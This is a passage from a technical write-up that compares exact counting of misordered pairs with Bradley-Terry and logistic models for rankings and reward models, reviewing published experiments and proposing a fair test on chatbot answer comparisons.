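Bradley-Terry without a prior also did poorly on log-likelihood, and markedly worse than with one. In the soccer data, for example, 1,976 teams played only 7,208 matches, about seven per team, so some teams probably won or lost every match. The result of comparing counting with Bradley-Terry can therefore depend heavily on whether Bradley-Terry has a prior.

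These results are limited evidence about accuracy. For the sports and games, no model predicted much better than chance, so there was little room for the models to differ. Because results were held out at random, the same two competitors also often appear together in both the training and test data. The 29 hyenas, for example, had 1,913 interactions, an average of almost five for every possible pair. Predicting the outcome between two hyenas that have met before is easier than predicting it for a pair that has never met, and much easier than scoring a new chatbot answer.

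De Bacco and colleagues tested SpringRank, which treats each comparison as a spring that pulls the winner to one unit above the loser. The scores minimize the sum of (score gap − 1)², so solving a set of linear equations is enough to find them. The researchers ran 50 rounds of five-fold cross-validation on faculty hiring, village support networks, parakeets and college basketball. SpringRank was at least as accurate as Bradley-Terry in 62 to 100 percent of the test sets, depending on the network. It had the better log-likelihood in most test sets for six of the nine networks.

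However, "accuracy" here is based on the probability a model gave to the actual outcome, not the share of pairs it ordered correctly. Like the sigmoid loss, this measure rewards overconfidence. De Bacco and colleagues also adjusted the steepness of SpringRank's curve to maximize this measure on the training data, which may explain some of its lead. In Jerdee and Newman's tests, by contrast, SpringRank had a lower log-likelihood than Bradley-Terry with a prior. De Bacco and colleagues had instead regularized Bradley-Terry only when its scores would otherwise have been undefined, by adding weak links between all pairs.

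They also compared the share of pairs that each method, including the minimum violations ranking, ordered correctly. SpringRank matched or beat SyncRank, the best of the methods that produce only an order. This is weak evidence against exact counting, since they note that the search for the fewest violations usually has to rely on shortcuts that can stop at a poor solution. The Formula 1 test described earlier used an exact method but compared it only with random search.

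### Tests on ordinary classifiers

More evidence comes from classification, where each example has its own label. A weighted sum fitted to comparisons classifies the feature differences between the two options, so results from classification should carry over to some extent.

Ustun and Rudin compared their integer program with standard methods on eight datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. The program minimized the 0-1 loss plus a small penalty on the number of features, with whole-number weights from −10 to 10. The table shows the test error (%) for four of the datasets, with training error in parentheses. The lasso is logistic regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, and the support vector machine uses the hinge loss.

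| Dataset | Examples | Integer program | Lasso | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 250 | 0.8 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.4 (0.4) |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 3.4 (3.2) | 3.4 (2.9) | 3.1 (2.7) |
| Spam | 4,601 | 6.3 (5.7) | 10.0 (9.5) | 7.8 (8.1) |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The integer program's test and training errors differ by at most 0.8 points, or two firms in the bankruptcy data, which suggests that exact counting did not overfit badly. On the three datasets other than spam, the solver proved that it had found the best solution, and the methods were practically tied. The small whole-number weights may have helped, because they limit how closely the program can fit noise.

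The integer program did best on spam, but that result is harder to interpret. The solver hadn't proved its solution optimal when its ten minutes ran out. The standard methods may also have been poorly tuned. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights misclassified 26.3 percent of the test data and almost as much of the training data, which suggests that the penalty was far too strong. Ustun and Rudin also report that letting the solver run for an hour may lead to overfitting, in which case the time limit acted as regularization.

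Other exact solvers have had trouble with larger problems. Xue and colleagues tried one that Nguyen and Sanner published in 2013, and it hadn't finished after several hours. Xue and colleagues' own approximate search changes one weight at a time. On pairs of image categories, it was about as accurate as a support vector machine on unaltered test images. But its majority vote of 100 runs took 1.7 hours on 10,000 images, while the support vector machine took about 11 seconds.

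Ghanbari, Li and Scheinberg (2019), in *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers*, replace the count with a formula. They assume that a classifier's scores roughly follow a normal curve. Under this assumption, the expected share of misordered pairs in a set of comparisons depends only on the average score gap divided by its standard deviation. The formula is quick to minimize because it uses only the averages and covariances of the features.

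They tested this on 5,000 simulated examples, after swapping some of the training labels but leaving the test labels correct. The table gives the percentage of test examples each method classified correctly.

| Features | Labels swapped | Approximate 0-1 loss | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 500 | 5% | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| 500 | 10% | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 97.9 | 97.8 |
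| 1,000 | 5% | 97.2 | 94.2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| 2,500 | 0% | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| 2,500 | 10% | 92.5 | 92.6 |

When some labels were swapped, the approximation beat logistic regression by 2 to 4 points with 500 or 1,000 features. The two methods were nearly equal with 2,500 features, where the averages and covariances were harder to estimate. The test favored the approximation because the simulated features followed a normal distribution and logistic regression had no penalty. The datasets also differed in how evenly they split between the two classes, so the swapped labels may not explain all of the differences between rows.

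The approximation is also less robust than a real count, because one extreme mislabeled example can move an average far. In the earlier example with five comparisons of facts and clarity, minimizing the formula gives correct facts a negative weight, just as the hinge and logistic losses did.

Without added errors, logistic regression was more accurate on 14 of 21 real datasets, the approximation was more accurate on six, and they tied on one. Most of the differences were under two percentage points. The largest was on a forest cover dataset, where logistic regression classified 75.6 percent correctly and the approximation 55.0 percent.

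Mukherjee and colleagues report simulations in which the amount of noise varied with the features. With few features relative to the number of examples, a support vector machine did better than logistic regression. This shows that logistic regression can do worse than another method when its assumption about noise is wrong. It doesn't show that counting would also have done better, because both methods use convex losses.

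None of these experiments gives much evidence that exact counting predicts new comparisons less accurately, and they don't show a consistent advantage for counting on ordinary data either. Its clearest advantage would be on data with many wrong labels and a restricted reward, but the tests with added errors used approximations instead of exact counts.

### A fair test

A better experiment would use both methods to fit the same kind of reward to the same comparisons of chatbot answers. Exact counting limits the size of the experiment, so a realistic design might take answer features from an existing language model, compress them to about ten, and fit a weighted sum to 1,000 comparisons. A smoothed count could be compared with the exact one in this small test, and stand in for it on larger rewards. The researchers should report whether the solver proved its solution optimal, since a solution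 from a search that stops early may predict new comparisons better or worse than the true minimum.

Both fits need regularization. Bradley-Terry can use a penalty on squared weights, and counting can use a limit on the number of features or a small penalty that breaks ties. The researchers should choose the regularization setting for each method on a separate validation set, trying about the same number of values for both. An unpenalized Bradley-Terry fit is useful only as a reference, because beating it is weak evidence for a method.

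All comparisons that share a prompt should go into the same split of the data (training, validation or test). Otherwise the reward may do well on the test because it was trained on some of the same answers. For a fixed list such as chess players, a new player has no score, so the test should instead hold out every label on some pairs. As a control, both methods can be refit to coin-toss labels. If either method's accuracy on the test set's coin-toss labels is clearly above 50 percent, information is leaking from the test data into training.

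The researchers should report both accuracy and log loss, and fit a temperature for each method on the validation set before calculating log loss.

The test should also add errors at known rates, for example by flipping 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the training labels and leaving the test labels alone. Real labels already contain errors, so the total rate will be higher. If 20 percent are already wrong, flipping a random 20 percent makes 32 percent wrong. In one version, every pair should be equally likely to be flipped, which should favor counting. In another, the flips should fall mostly on close pairs, as Bradley-Terry assumes, using a reward trained on separate data to identify those pairs. Flips that depend on length would show how a shared bias affects both methods. Repeating everything with 250, 1,000 and 4,000 training comparisons, or as many as the solver can handle, would show whether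 counting catches up as the data grow.

The test set must be large because the difference in accuracy may be small. If two rewards disagree on 10 percent of pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 independent test comparisons and 0.2 points with 25,000. The gap of about 0.4 points in the simulation with 250 labels would be undetectable with 1,000 comparisons and barely detectable with 25,000. If several comparisons share a prompt, the standard error will usually be larger, and researchers can estimate it by resampling whole prompts instead of single comparisons.
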